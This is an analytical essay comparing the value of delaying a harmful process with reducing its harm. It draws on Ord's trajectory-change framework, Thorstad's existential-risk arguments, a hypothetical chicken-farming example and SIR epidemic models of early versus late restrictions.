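# Delaying a harmful expansion or improving it: how the value of each changes over time

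## What delay and improvement are, and what each is compared with

Some processes do more harm as they grow. Industrial animal farming is the usual example, and on some moral views the settlement of space would be another. People who cannot stop such a process can still try to delay it or make it less harmful. Either approach can avert harm, but how much each averts depends on different features of the process. Improvement may avert more harm than delay over a long period even if it averts less over a shorter one.

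*Peter Singer Animal Liberation*, an online introduction to the philosopher's case against factory farming, puts its scale at more than 80 billion land animals a year and lists extreme crowding, disease and injury among the things they suffer. In a hypothetical country where factory farming is still spreading, industrial barns hold 10 million chickens today, the flock will grow by a million birds a year, and the farms will close permanently in forty years. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Campaigners can win one of two laws. The first is a two-year moratorium on new barns, which holds the flock at 10 million for two years and then lets it grow as it would have, two years late. The second lets building continue but requires farmers to treat the birds better, which reduces each bird's suffering by a tenth.

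### Harm as an area

The harm rate, h(t), is the harm the process does per year at time t. The unit of harm in the example is the bird-year, which is one chicken living for one year in the barns as they are now. The harm rate starts at 10 million bird-years per year and climbs to 50 million in year 40. Total harm is the area under this curve, which is 1,200 million bird-years (forty years at an average of 30 million). The curve is the baseline, or what happens if neither law passes. Each law changes the curve, and the law's value is the area between the changed curve and the baseline.

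The welfare law is an improvement, meaning a change that lowers the harm rate by a fraction ε without changing when the process grows. Here ε is a tenth, so the law averts a tenth of 1,200 million bird-years, or 120 million.

The moratorium is a delay, a change that makes the process reach every later stage a fixed time Δ later than it would have. The country spends two extra years at 10 million birds, which adds 20 million bird-years of harm, and then follows the first thirty-eight years of the baseline. It never reaches the baseline's last two years, when the flock would have been close to 50 million and the harm would have totaled 98 million bird-years. So the moratorium prevents 98 − 20 = 78 million bird-years of harm. Over the whole period, the benefit of a delay is the harm in the worst stretch of the process, which now falls after the closing date, minus the harm added by the extra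 time at the start.

### Ord's four changes to a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord drew the same picture for humanity as a whole in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025). His curve v(t) is the value of humanity at each moment, from the present (t = 0) to humanity's end at time τ. The area under the curve is the total value of humanity's future, equal to the average height v̄ times the duration τ. Nobody knows the curve's shape, but Ord observes that for a few simple ways of moving the curve, the shape hardly matters, and a few numbers are enough to calculate how much value the move adds.

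He names four changes to the curve. An advancement shifts the whole future curve left by a short time δt, so that humanity reaches every level of value that much sooner. A speed-up compresses the curve horizontally by a factor γ, so with γ = 1.01, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101. A gain raises the curve by a fixed amount δv at every date, and an enhancement multiplies its height at every date by a factor γ.

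| Change | Altered curve | Value added if the end stays where it was | Value added if the end shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | v(t + δt) | ≈ (v(τ) − v(0)) · δt | ≈ −v(0) · δt |
| Speed-up | v(γ · t) | ≈ (v(τ) − v̄) · (1 − 1/γ) · τ | −v̄ · (1 − 1/γ) · τ |
| Gain | v(t) + δv | δv · τ | (timing unchanged) |
| Enhancement | γ · v(t) | (γ − 1) · v̄ · τ | (timing unchanged) |

The first formula comes from dividing up the area. An advancement with an unchanged end removes a thin slice at the beginning, of height v(0) and width δt, and adds a slice of the same width at the end, where the height is v(τ). The area in between only shifts slightly. Treating the slices as rectangles introduces little error. Ord puts it at under 5% in each slice for advancements of up to a year, if value changes by less than 5% a year.

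Ord treats a delay as an advancement with the sign of δt reversed. The only complication is a gap between the present and the moment when the postponed curve begins. Ord fills this gap with a flat line at the present level, just as a moratorium on new barns holds the flock at its present size.

When the curve stands for harm, value is negative, so v = −h. Substituting this and δt = −Δ into the first formula cancels the two minus signs, so a delay with an unchanged end saves about (h(τ) − h(0)) · Δ. In the example, that is (50 − 10) × 2 = 80 million bird-years, compared with the exact figure of 78 million. By this formula, a delay helps only if the harm rate is higher at the end than it is now. Delaying a process already past its peak adds harm, because the process spends longer near the peak.

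An improvement corresponds to the enhancement, but a factor above one, which raises a positive curve, would deepen the harm on a curve below zero. Improving a harmful process therefore means multiplying by a factor below one, 1 − ε, which Ord would call a "diminution" on his positive curve. This prevents a fraction ε of all the harm that would have occurred, which equals ε times the average harm rate times the duration.

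The other two changes also have harmful counterparts. Permanently buying out barns for 100,000 birds, if nobody built others to replace them, would act like a gain. It would save 4 million bird-years over the forty years, no matter how large the rest of the industry became. The counterpart of a speed-up is a slow-down, in which the process falls steadily further behind its old schedule. Ord doubts that lasting speed-ups are easy to achieve. Bringing about a breakthrough that would have happened eventually only makes it happen earlier, which is an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, which occurred independently in at least five parts of the world. For the same reason, many slow-downs turn out to be delays. A tax that slows the building of barns for a decade and then lapses leaves the industry a fixed number of years behind.

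The comparison depends most on how each saving scales with the length of the future. The value of an advancement depends only on the height of the curve at two dates, so it does not grow as the future gets longer, whereas the value of an enhancement does. Suppose the chicken industry levelled off at 50 million birds in year 40 and then carried on until year 400. The two-year moratorium would still save 80 million bird-years, while the welfare law, if it held throughout, would save 1,920 million. The next section derives the break-even horizon, the date at which the two savings are equal.

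### Whether the improvement would have come anyway

That figure of 1,920 million is correct only if nobody would otherwise ever improve the barns. Ord questions this kind of assumption for both gains and enhancements, because the better state of affairs might have come about later without the present effort. A scientific discovery makes every later year better than it would be without the discovery, but someone else would usually have made it some years later. In that case, the first discoverer deserves credit only for the years in between.

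The same correction applies to the welfare law. If the country would have passed it in year 10 anyway, the campaign has added ten years of better treatment rather than forty, and those are the years when the flock is smallest. The harm in those years comes to 150 million bird-years. The law prevents a tenth of that, so the improvement is worth 15 million bird-years instead of 120 million, even though the law does just as much for each bird. The date when the reform would have come anyway is probably the easiest input to leave out of the comparison, because nobody has passed the law yet.

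Ord thinks the difficulty is serious for many proposed enhancements and names the cases it affects least. One is saving something irreplaceable from destruction. Another is lock-in, a point after which some feature of the process, such as the values that guide it, can hardly be changed. If the country were about to sign a treaty permanently fixing its farm standards, a reform won just before the signing might last as long as the farms do, but if it missed that date it might never happen.

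An improvement can also wear off, for example if inspectors stop visiting or a later government guts the law. Ord represents this by multiplying the effect by a decay curve that starts at one and falls over time. He also offers a cruder version, in which the effect stays at full strength for a set period and then disappears. How long an effect lasts (its persistence) is separate from whether it would have happened without the campaign, and a campaign can fail on either count.

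### Whether the end of the process moves

The baseline for a delay includes when the farms would have closed without it. The moratorium saved 78 million bird-years because the farms closed in year 40 with or without it, but whether a delay leaves the closing date unchanged depends on why the farms close.

Suppose a cheap substitute for chicken, developed abroad, reaches the country in year 40 and puts the farms out of business. The local moratorium does not affect that date, so this is a fixed end, which economists call exogenous. Suppose instead that voters close the farms, but only once the flock has reached 50 million and the industry has become impossible to ignore. The moratorium delays the flock's growth and therefore the closure, which happens in year 42. This is a moving, or endogenous, end.

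With a moving end, the country has two additional years at 10 million birds and then goes through the whole baseline of 1,200 million bird-years, for a total of 1,220 million. The moratorium prevents no harm and adds 20 million bird-years. This matches Ord's formula for an advancement whose end also shifts, −v(0) · δt, which with the signs reversed gives an added harm of h(0) · Δ for the delay. If the process has not begun when the delay takes effect, h(0) is zero, so the delay adds no harm and the same amount of harm happens on later dates.

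An analyst can easily miss this by counting harm only up to a set date, the horizon T, which need not be when the process ends. An analyst who stops at year 40 will record the moratorium's 78 million as a success even when the process ends later, because the count leaves out the 98 million bird-years of years 41 and 42.

A delay may also fail to last. Builders who have waited two years may work faster afterwards, and if the industry is back on its old path by year 10, only the harm avoided before then counts. Ord's formula for a temporary advancement, with the signs changed, puts the saving at roughly the rise in the harm rate up to the date of catch-up, times the length of the delay: about (20 − 10) × 2 = 20 million bird-years. In that case it no longer matters whether the end would have moved, since the old schedule has resumed long before. (Ord notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's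 argument about delayed space settlement concerns a temporary advancement of this sort.)

The distinction between the two ends matters most for human progress as a whole, the subject of Ord's short 2024 paper *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. The usual argument for hastening progress is that quality of life has trended upwards, so if science, institutions and moral norms all got a year ahead of schedule, each later year would tend to be better than it would otherwise have been. Ord accepts the trend but points out that humanity's future also has an end. If humanity ends because the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, hastening progress swaps a year at today's quality of life for a year at the final quality, which could be far higher. If it ends through nuclear war, exhausted resources or accumulated decadence, the end probably comes a year sooner too, and the future is the same as before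 minus one year at the present level. Ord compares this with skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, which brings the listener to the best songs sooner but means hearing one song fewer.

Ord argues that the historical record of rising living standards cannot settle whether progress is good, because it does not show whether progress also brings the end closer. He does not conclude that progress is bad, and he does not guess which kind of end is more likely. Economic models tend to hide the problem by assuming that progress continues forever, so shifting the curve to the left always reveals more of it. Ord compares this to a Ponzi scheme in which each year's benefits are taken from the next year's and the debt never falls due.

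Ord thinks one way to rescue the argument for progress is promising. If the final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance that the end is fixed is enough to make advancement worthwhile in expectation. The same reasoning applies to delaying harm. If the end is fixed with probability p, the expected saving is p · (h(τ) − h(0)) · Δ − (1 − p) · h(0) · Δ, which is positive whenever p exceeds h(0)/h(τ). For the chicken farms the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. For a harmful process that has not started, h(0) is zero, so any chance of a fixed end is enough. Delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the end might move, but someone who proposes a delay should have a view about what will eventually stop the process and adjust the expected saving accordingly.

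If uniform advancement turns out to be bad, Ord's alternative is to advance some kinds of progress ahead of others, such as moral and institutional progress ahead of technology. This changes the shape of the curve as well as its timing. Applied to a harmful process, it looks more like an improvement than a delay, although it might include slowing the technology down.

### Later harm, and harm that does not add up

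In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter's first reaction was that Ord seemed to assume a discount rate of zero, so that a benefit in a thousand years counts for as much as the same benefit now. Another commenter agreed and quoted Ord on the point. Ord had written that a discount rate on value itself, which economists call pure time preference, does give a reason to hasten progress, but that the reason is impatience, because good things come sooner even if there are fewer of them. He argued that if hastening progress is a loss from a patient point of view, the remaining case for it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

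The dispute matters a good deal for delay. Suppose a process has not begun, and a two-year delay would move both its start and its end by two years and change nothing else. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, the delay reduces the discounted total of harm by about 2%, so it appears worthwhile. Yet just as many animals suffer, just as badly, and the reduction comes entirely from caring less about those who live later. Ord's reply will not persuade someone who knowingly accepts pure time preference, but it does identify what that person has to defend.

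Ord's chapter gives reasons for not accepting it. Experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive benefits, even if they are impatient about their own. Treating people equally whenever they live is also a moral consideration in its own right. Ord says that most moral philosophers share his view, as did the economists Pigou, Ramsey and Harrod. He handles other grounds for discounting separately. Economists discount money because people can invest it and because later recipients tend to be richer, but neither reason applies to suffering. They also discount for risk, since the future benefit may never arrive. Ord prefers to account for that uncertainty in the length of the curve. For a harmful process, the chance that an outside event stops it before the postponed harm occurs is a chance of a fixed end. It belongs in the probability p above, and discounting for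 it as well would count it twice.

The other large assumption is that harm can be assigned to particular years and added up, with each year's harm independent of what happens in other years. This holds on many theories, including the view that totals wellbeing and a version of the average view that takes the average at each moment and sums over time. Ord lists two theories on which it fails. On one, only the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live matters. On the other, each additional life adds less value the more lives there are in the whole of history. On both, a year's contribution depends on how many individuals live in all the other years, so the area under a curve no longer measures anything that matters on the theory.

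Some moral considerations, such as the personal freedoms and unbreakable rules that Ord names, do not concern amounts of value. A campaigner who believes that nobody may keep animals in industrial barns on any terms might refuse to support the welfare law even if she agrees that it averts 120 million bird-years of harm and the moratorium only 78 million. The areas measure how much more harm there would be if she refused, but they don't settle whether she should.

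## The arithmetic: when an improvement overtakes a delay

Over forty years the welfare law averted more harm than the moratorium, 120 million bird-years against 78 million. Had the cheap substitute arrived in year 10 and put the farms out of business then, the moratorium would have come out ahead, with 18 million bird-years against 15 million. The two laws avert the same total if the farms close 17.7 years from now, so that is their break-even horizon. (They are also level if the farms close in a little over two years, because the welfare law helps the birds already in the barns from its first day.)

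Ord says his framework can be used to find this kind of cut-off, but he does not derive it for a delay and a proportional improvement. The derivations here use only his definitions, but they are not his. They compare delaying a process by one year (Δ = 1) with improving it by 1% (ε = 0.01). The process starts from zero harm and ends at a fixed date T. Starting from zero keeps the algebra short because the delay then adds no harm at the beginning.

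Write H(T) for all the harm the process does up to T on the baseline. The delayed process gets only as far by T as the baseline got by T − Δ. The delay therefore averts the harm of the last Δ years, which is about h(T) · Δ, and the improvement averts ε · H(T). The two are equal when

H(T) / h(T) = Δ / ε.

The left side is the number of years the process would have to run at its final harm rate to do all the harm it has done so far. The right side is 100 years for a one-year delay and a 1% improvement, so the improvement overtakes the delay once the total harm equals 100 years of harm at the final rate. Only the ratio of Δ to ε matters, so a two-year delay and a 2% improvement break even at almost the same date.

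### How the shape of growth moves the date

The simplest process jumps to its full size on the first day and stays there. Total harm is then h · T, the delay averts h · Δ, and the improvement averts ε · h · T, so the break-even horizon is Δ/ε, or 100 years. Ord reaches a similar rule when he compares an advancement with a reduction in the risk of human extinction, for a future in which value is at a high plateau most of the time. The advancement is better if its length, as a fraction of humanity's lifespan, is greater than the proportional rise in the chance of survival. If humanity lasts a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a proportional rise of one in a million in that chance.

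Now let the harm rate grow as the n-th power of time, h(t) = a · tⁿ. Total harm up to T is a · Tⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), which is T/(n + 1) years' worth at the final rate. The break-even horizon is therefore about (n + 1) · Δ/ε:

- 200 years for linear growth (n = 1)
- 300 years for quadratic growth (n = 2)
- 400 years for cubic growth (n = 3), the shape Ord suggests for a civilization spreading through space in all directions

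The exact figures, which account for growth within the last year, are 199.5, 299.0 and 398.5 years. Growth postpones the break-even because it concentrates harm at the end, which is the part a delay removes. In a process that has grown linearly for 200 years, the last year is twice as harmful as the average one, so removing it cuts total harm by 2/200, or 1%.

The improvement overtakes the delay sooner in yearly figures than in totals. In year t the delay averts roughly the amount by which the harm rate has risen over the past Δ years, while the improvement averts ε · h(t). The improvement therefore averts more per year once the harm rate is growing by less than ε/Δ, or 1%, a year. A linear process slows to 1% growth in year 100 and a cubic one in year 300. The totals become equal a century later in each case, because the delay averted more harm in the earlier years.

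Exponential growth is different because it never slows in percentage terms. If h(t) = h₀ · e^(gt), a delay of Δ years lowers the harm rate by the same fraction, 1 − e^(−gΔ), at every date after the start. Ord similarly observes that advancements act just like enhancements on an exponential curve. At 3% growth, a one-year delay is as good as a lasting cut of 2.96%, so a 1% improvement never catches up while the growth lasts. At 0.5% growth, the improvement overtakes the delay after 138 years, and at 0.9% after about 250. The break-even horizon goes to infinity as growth approaches 1% a year.

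I don't think a campaigner should put much weight on the word "never" here, because nothing grows at 3% forever. David Thorstad illustrates this with world income per head in *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing human extinction. If income grew from today's $12,000 at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Once growth stops, the improvement overtakes the delay fairly soon. A process that has grown at 3% for a long time has done about 33 years' worth of harm at its current rate (1/g). If it then levels off, the total reaches the required hundred years' worth after another 67 years.

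Many real expansions follow an S-shaped curve, with rapid growth at first and then a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve, h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, k the early growth rate and m the midpoint, when the harm rate is half of K. Because the curve is symmetrical about the midpoint, the harm done before it equals the amount by which the later harm falls short of the ceiling. Long afterwards, the total is therefore K · (T − m), as if the process had jumped to full size at m. So the improvement overtakes the delay about Δ/ε, or 100 years, after the midpoint. With early growth of 10% a year, this is accurate to within a year. With early growth of 3%, the figure is 92 years, because the harm rate is still a little below its ceiling by then. A boom whose midpoint is forty years away has a break-even horizon of about 140 years, although during the boom it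 looked as if the improvement would never overtake the delay.

The break-even usually comes sooner if the end might move, because the delay averts harm only if the end is fixed. If the probability of a fixed end is p, the delay's expected saving is p · h(T) · Δ, and the improvement overtakes the delay once the process has done p · Δ/ε years' worth of harm at its final rate. With even odds, that is 50 years' worth instead of 100. For a constant harm rate or growth by a power of time, this halves the break-even horizon, from 200 years to 100 in the linear case. For the boom whose midpoint is forty years away, only the stretch after the midpoint halves, so the horizon falls from about 140 years to about 90. At 3% exponential growth, the improvement still never overtakes the delay, because the total harm never exceeds about 33 years' worth at the final rate.

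### Improvements that fade

Suppose now that the improvement fades instead of keeping its full strength. Its effect at time t is ε · e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate of fading, and its mean lifetime is L = 1/λ. At a constant harm rate, the total harm it averts can't exceed ε · h · L. The delay averts h · Δ in its first year, so the improvement overtakes it only if L exceeds Δ/ε, or 100 years. This takes 139 years if the mean lifetime is 200 years, and 105 years if it is 1,000. A welfare rule with a 10% chance of repeal in every decade has a mean lifetime of about 95 years. If such a rule cut harm by 1%, it would avert slightly less harm than a one-year delay, however long the process runs.

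A growing harm rate makes fading more costly, because the improvement is strongest when there is least harm to reduce. Under linear growth, h(t) = a · t, the fading improvement has by time T averted

ε · a · L² · [1 − (1 + T/L) · e^(−T/L)],

and the delay has averted about a · Δ · T. With a mean lifetime of 1,000 years, the improvement overtakes the delay after about 230 years, slightly later than the 200 it would take if it did not fade. Around year 1,800 it has averted three times as much. But its total is by then approaching a ceiling of ε · a · L², or 10,000 · a, while the delay's saving keeps rising with the harm rate and reaches the same figure after about 10,000 years. From then on the delay is ahead again.

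Someone comparing the two would therefore prefer the delay at year 100, the improvement at year 2,000, and the delay again at year 20,000. This double crossing does not depend on the fading being exponential. In Ord's cruder version, where the improvement vanishes after 1,000 years, the crossings are at 200 and 5,000 years.

If the improvement fades too quickly, the two crossings merge and it never overtakes the delay. To overtake it, the improvement needs a mean lifetime of at least about 335 years under linear growth, about 590 under quadratic growth and about 850 under cubic growth. These are long lifetimes for anything a legislature does, and much longer than the 100 years that is enough when the harm rate is constant.

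### Delays that fade, and reforms that were coming anyway

The return crossing at 10,000 years relies on a generous assumption about the delay. The process must still be running one year late after ten millennia. Catch-up can end a delay much sooner. Suppose the process returns to its old schedule at date c. By Ord's formula for temporary changes, the delay's saving stops at about h(c) · Δ and stays there, while a lasting improvement goes on averting harm. Under linear growth, the break-even horizon becomes

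T = √(2 · c · Δ/ε),

provided that c comes before the original break-even date. If the process catches up in year 50, the improvement overtakes in year 100 instead of year 200.

Catch-up matters most when growth is exponential. Delaying a process that grows at 3% is so effective because the gap between the delayed and undelayed process widens every year. If the delayed process catches up in year 50, that gap closes, and a 1% improvement, which would otherwise never have matched the delay, does so just before year 90. When the harm rate is constant, catch-up doesn't reduce the delay's benefit, because all of that benefit came in the year before the process started, and a process already running at full size has no later stage to catch up to.

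Catch-up can also be gradual. If the delay shrinks continuously with a mean lifetime of M years, its saving under linear growth is about a · Δ · M · (1 − e^(−T/M)), which levels off at a · Δ · M. With M at 50 years, the improvement overtakes the delay after about 92 years, close to the result for a sudden catch-up in year 50. A rough estimate therefore requires knowing only about how long the delay will last, because the exact path back to schedule makes little difference.

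If the same reform would have come R years later anyway, the campaign adds only those R years of improvement. At a constant harm rate, it averts ε · h · R, or ε · R years' worth of harm at the current rate. The delay averts Δ years' worth, so the reform beats it only if ε · R exceeds Δ. To beat a one-year delay, a campaign for a 1% reform must bring it forward by more than a century, which no campaigner could plausibly claim. A reform that halves the harm matches a one-year delay if it comes two years early.

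Growth in the harm again favors the delay over the improvement. Suppose the harm rate rises by one unit a year, and a campaign now wins a reform that cuts harm by 30% and would otherwise have come in year 20. The reform averts 30% of the 200 units of harm in those twenty years, or 60 units, and nothing afterwards. A one-year delay averts one unit a year until year 20 and 0.7 units a year after that, because the reform would by then have reduced the harm anyway. The reform has averted more harm in total from about year 6 to year 77. After that, the delay stays ahead for as long as the harm remains a year behind its original course, because it keeps averting harm every year.

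### When nobody knows the end date

Most processes have no known end date. Suppose an outside event has the same small chance r of ending the process each year, whether or not anyone has delayed it. The chance that the process is still running in year t is then e^(−rt), and the expected total harm is the area under h(t) · e^(−rt).

The delay postpones every stage by Δ, and the process has to survive those extra Δ years to reach it. Its chance of doing so is e^(−rΔ). The expected harm of every stage therefore falls by the same fraction, so the delay is equivalent to a cut of

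1 − e^(−rΔ), or roughly r · Δ,

whatever the shape of growth. The improvement is better when ε is larger than this, which for a one-year delay and a 1% improvement means that r is below about 1% a year. In other words, the process has to have an expected duration of more than about 100 years.

Cubic growth quadrupled the break-even horizon for a known end date, but growth drops out of this formula because it has two effects that cancel when the chance of ending is constant. It helps the delay at any given end date, and it shifts the expected harm towards later end dates, where the improvement does well. If r is 1% a year, the expected harm falls on average in year 100 for a constant process and year 400 for a cubic one, the same numbers as the two break-even horizons.

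The formula applies only when the expected harm is finite. It is always finite if growth follows a power of time, but if growth is exponential, it is finite only when the growth rate g is smaller than r, the annual chance that the process ends. At 3% growth and a 1% chance of ending, the delay and the improvement each avert infinite expected harm, so their ratio is undefined. Growth must eventually stop, and the result applies again if the calculation includes that limit. With r at 0.5% a year, the improvement then averts more harm in expectation, even though the delay is better in every future where the process ends before the growth stops.

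Discounting at a yearly rate r would reduce the delayed harm by the same fraction, but here some of the harm never happens, because the process ends before reaching it. This requires the chance of ending to apply in each calendar year, whether or not the process has started. If the event could happen only after the process started, a delay would postpone the risk along with the harm and would prevent no harm.

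At a constant harm rate, an improvement that fades at rate λ beats the delay only if λ + r is below ε/Δ, where r is the yearly chance that the process ends. For a 1% improvement and a one-year delay, that limit is 1% a year. The double crossing still occurs when the end date is uncertain. Under linear growth, a 1% improvement with a mean lifetime of 1,000 years beats the one-year delay if the expected duration of the process is between about 127 and 7,900 years. The delay does better if the expected duration is shorter or longer than that.

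### High background risk

People disagree about how large r might be for any process that depends on human civilization, since r can't be lower than the risk that civilization ends. *High risk, low reward* mentions two well-known estimates. Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the astronomer Martin Rees has put the chance of civilizational collapse by then at 50%. Thorstad argues that such figures are a reason to care less about securing the long-term future, though people usually take them as a reason to care more.

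His basic model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v · (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. Eliminating a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f · v in either case, so a high risk does not make reducing it any more valuable, because the people saved this century, or their descendants, still face the same danger in every later one.

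The effect remains if value grows over time. At a 20% risk per century, Thorstad's formulas make the future worth 20 times as much as the present century under linear growth, 180 times under quadratic growth and 2,420 times under cubic growth. These multiples are larger than without growth, but they also depend more heavily on the risk. Under linear growth, the value of the future varies roughly with 1/r², so reducing the risk from 20% to 2% multiplies that value by more than a hundred.

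In a later working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad takes a projection in which ten billion people live on Earth in every century for a million years, for a total of 10¹⁴ future lives. A 20% risk of extinction per century reduces the expected number to 4 × 10¹⁰, or 40 billion. At that level of risk, a change to the distant future can be expected to affect few people. Thorstad mainly discusses efforts to prevent extinction, but in *High risk, low reward* he suggests that the same uncertainty should also lower the value of other attempts to improve the long-term future.

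High risk lowers the value of a lasting improvement. If the harm rate is constant, an improvement that cuts harm by 1% is worth about 1,000 years of current harm at a risk of 0.1% a century, but only about 4 years at 20% a century. The one-year delay is worth about a year of current harm in both cases. At the higher risk, the improvement loses nearly all of its advantage but still averts about four times as much harm as the delay. The delay would avert more only if r exceeded 1% a year, or 63% a century, which is more than even Rees's estimate implies.

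The result is different for longer delays. A risk of about 10% a century would be enough to make a ten-year delay better than a 1% improvement, so Thorstad's 20% would settle the choice in favor of the delay.

Risk might also fall. Under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and much lower risk if it survives them. With two centuries at 20% risk and every later century at 0.1%, his formula gives the future an expected value of about 640 centuries, so the 1% improvement is worth about 640 years of current harm. With fifty dangerous centuries instead of two, the improvement is again worth about four years, because humanity would almost certainly not survive to the safe period. For a growing process, a short dangerous period makes delay even worse compared with improvement, because most of the expected harm would then come in the safe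 centuries, when waiting another year hardly changes the chance that the process ends first.

Thorstad doubts that risk will drop so far so soon. He considers three reasons for expecting it (that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets) and finds none of them strong enough. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an online reply, rejects his wider conclusion about the value of reducing existential risk. In the critics' favor, an expected value has to average over views about the risk. Someone who gives a 90% chance to the risk staying at 20% a century, and a 10% chance to it being 0.1%, should expect a future worth about 103 centuries rather than four, with nearly all of that value coming from the 0.1% case.

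This helps the improvement only if the improvement lasts. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce extinction risk would still have successors millions of years from now, and the same doubt applies to animal welfare laws. If the harm rate is constant, a 1% improvement with a mean lifetime of 200 years is worth about 1.4 years of current harm at a 20% risk per century. With no risk, it would still be worth only 2 years, because the improvement itself fades. How long such an improvement lasts therefore matters much more to its value than whether civilization survives.

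The table gives the results for a one-year delay and a 1% improvement. Except in the last row, the process ends at a fixed, known date and the delay is permanent.

| Harm rate | When a lasting improvement overtakes the delay | General formula | Minimum mean lifetime for a fading improvement ever to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 years | Δ/ε | 100 years |
| Linear growth | 200 years | 2Δ/ε | about 335 years |
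| Quadratic growth | 300 years | 3Δ/ε | about 590 years |
| Cubic growth | 400 years | 4Δ/ε | about 850 years |
| Exponential growth at 3% a year | never, while growth lasts | never if 1 − e^(−gΔ) exceeds ε | no lifetime is long enough while growth lasts |
| S-shaped growth | about 100 years after the midpoint | m + Δ/ε | depends on the date of the midpoint |
| Any shape, with a constant yearly chance r of ending | ahead in expectation if r is below about 1% | ε > 1 − e^(−rΔ) | depends on r and the shape |

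## An epidemic: postponing the wave or making it smaller

In an epidemic, the same restriction can either postpone the wave or make it smaller, depending on when a government imposes it, whereas in the chicken example the delay and the improvement were two different laws. Researchers have also simulated this choice in detail, so we can compare the options without inventing a growth curve.

### Why an uncontrolled wave overshoots

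The standard model of an epidemic, SIR, divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Write s, i and r for the three shares, which add up to one. Infection spreads at a rate β, and infected people recover at a rate μ and are then immune:

s′ = −β · s · i

i′ = β · s · i − μ · i

r′ = μ · i

The ratio β/μ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, the number of people one infected person infects at the start. As the susceptible share s shrinks, that number falls to R₀ · s. Once s drops below 1/R₀, each infected person infects fewer than one other, and the wave starts to shrink. By then, a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has caught the disease. This share is the herd-immunity threshold, which is 58% for an R₀ of 2.4.

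The epidemic doesn't stop at the threshold, though. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021), in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*, point out that the number of infected people peaks there, so anyone not yet infected is at greater risk than ever. Many more people catch the disease as the wave recedes. With an R₀ of 2.4 and no restrictions, 88% of the population is eventually infected, and the 30 percentage points above the threshold are the overshoot.

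*Geometric approach for non pharmaceutical interventions in epidemiology* (Evain and Loeb, 2023) calculates the overshoot for a range of diseases. The last column below assumes that 0.5% of infected people die.

| R₀ | Herd-immunity threshold | Final share infected, no restrictions | Overshoot | Deaths in the overshoot, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 31.4% | 15 points | 74 |
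| 1.6 | 37.5% | 64.2% | 27 points | 133 |
| 2.0 | 50.0% | 79.7% | 30 points | 148 |
| 2.4 | 58.3% | 87.9% | 30 points | 148 |
| 4.0 | 75.0% | 98.0% | 23 points | 115 |

In this model, a temporary restriction can prevent at most the overshoot. If normal life resumes while more than 1/R₀ of the population is still susceptible, the few remaining cases start a new wave. Evain and Loeb simulated the same restriction lasting 20 weeks and 60 weeks, and the rebound was nearly the same size in both cases but came later after the longer restriction.

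### The same four weeks, early or late

In Evain and Loeb's first simulation, R₀ is 2.4 and a restriction lowers the reproduction number to 0.4 from week 22 to week 26. The final share infected falls from 88% to 82%. They explain results like this with a quantity that behaves like energy in mechanics:

E = R₀ − 1 − ln(R₀ · s) − R₀ · r

(The original notation for E is h, but that letter already stands for the harm rate here.) E stays constant while the epidemic runs freely. The higher E is when restrictions end for good, the more people eventually catch the disease, and if E is zero, the total stops at the threshold. A restriction therefore changes the final total only if it lowers E, which it does at the rate μ · (R₀ − R₁) · i, where R₁ is the reproduction number under the restriction in a fully susceptible population.

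People recover at the rate μ · i, so the restriction lowers E by a total of R₀ − R₁ times the share of the population that recovers while it is in force. In the simulation, E drops from about 0.52 to 0.27, so roughly an eighth of the population must have recovered in those four weeks. The restriction worked because many people were infectious during it, and each of them infected fewer others than they otherwise would have.

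Now suppose the government imposes the same four-week restriction much earlier, when one person in 10,000 is infected. Less than 0.02% of the population recovers during the restriction, so E hardly changes, and the final total falls by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The number of infected people shrinks for four weeks and then takes another 1.7 weeks to grow back to where it was, so the wave arrives 5.7 weeks late and is almost exactly as large.

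Postponing the wave also postpones the end of the epidemic, because the epidemic ends only when it runs short of people to infect. Evain and Loeb call this a "temporal shift" and contrast it with an improvement, which lowers the final total.

Di Lauro and colleagues find the same pattern in the 2009 influenza pandemic. Many schools outside Mexico closed after their first observed infection. When they reopened, nearly all their pupils were still susceptible, so the next outbreak was likely to be almost as large as the one they had avoided. The British summer holidays, by contrast, interrupted an epidemic already under way. There is evidence that they split it into two smaller peaks and significantly reduced the number of infections.

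### The ranking at week 26

Evain and Loeb also compare two restrictions. The stricter one lasts six weeks and lowers the reproduction number to 0.7. The milder one lasts four weeks and lowers it only to 0.8, but it is better timed, and fewer people catch the disease in the long run. After 26 weeks, however, fewer people have been infected under the stricter restriction. It comes too early for its strength, and many of the people it has protected by then catch the disease in the rebound.

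Evain and Loeb use this reversal to explain a disagreement among modelers. Some had counted deaths up to a fixed date and concluded that early restrictions saved lives, while others had looked further ahead and concluded the opposite. Both groups could be right for the period they considered. Evain and Loeb compare an early, strict restriction to a free loan, which helps until it has to be repaid.

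The ranking also reversed in the earlier arithmetic, but there the delay kept its saving. Here the delay loses most of its saving when the postponed wave arrives. Simulating one pair of restrictions shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is.

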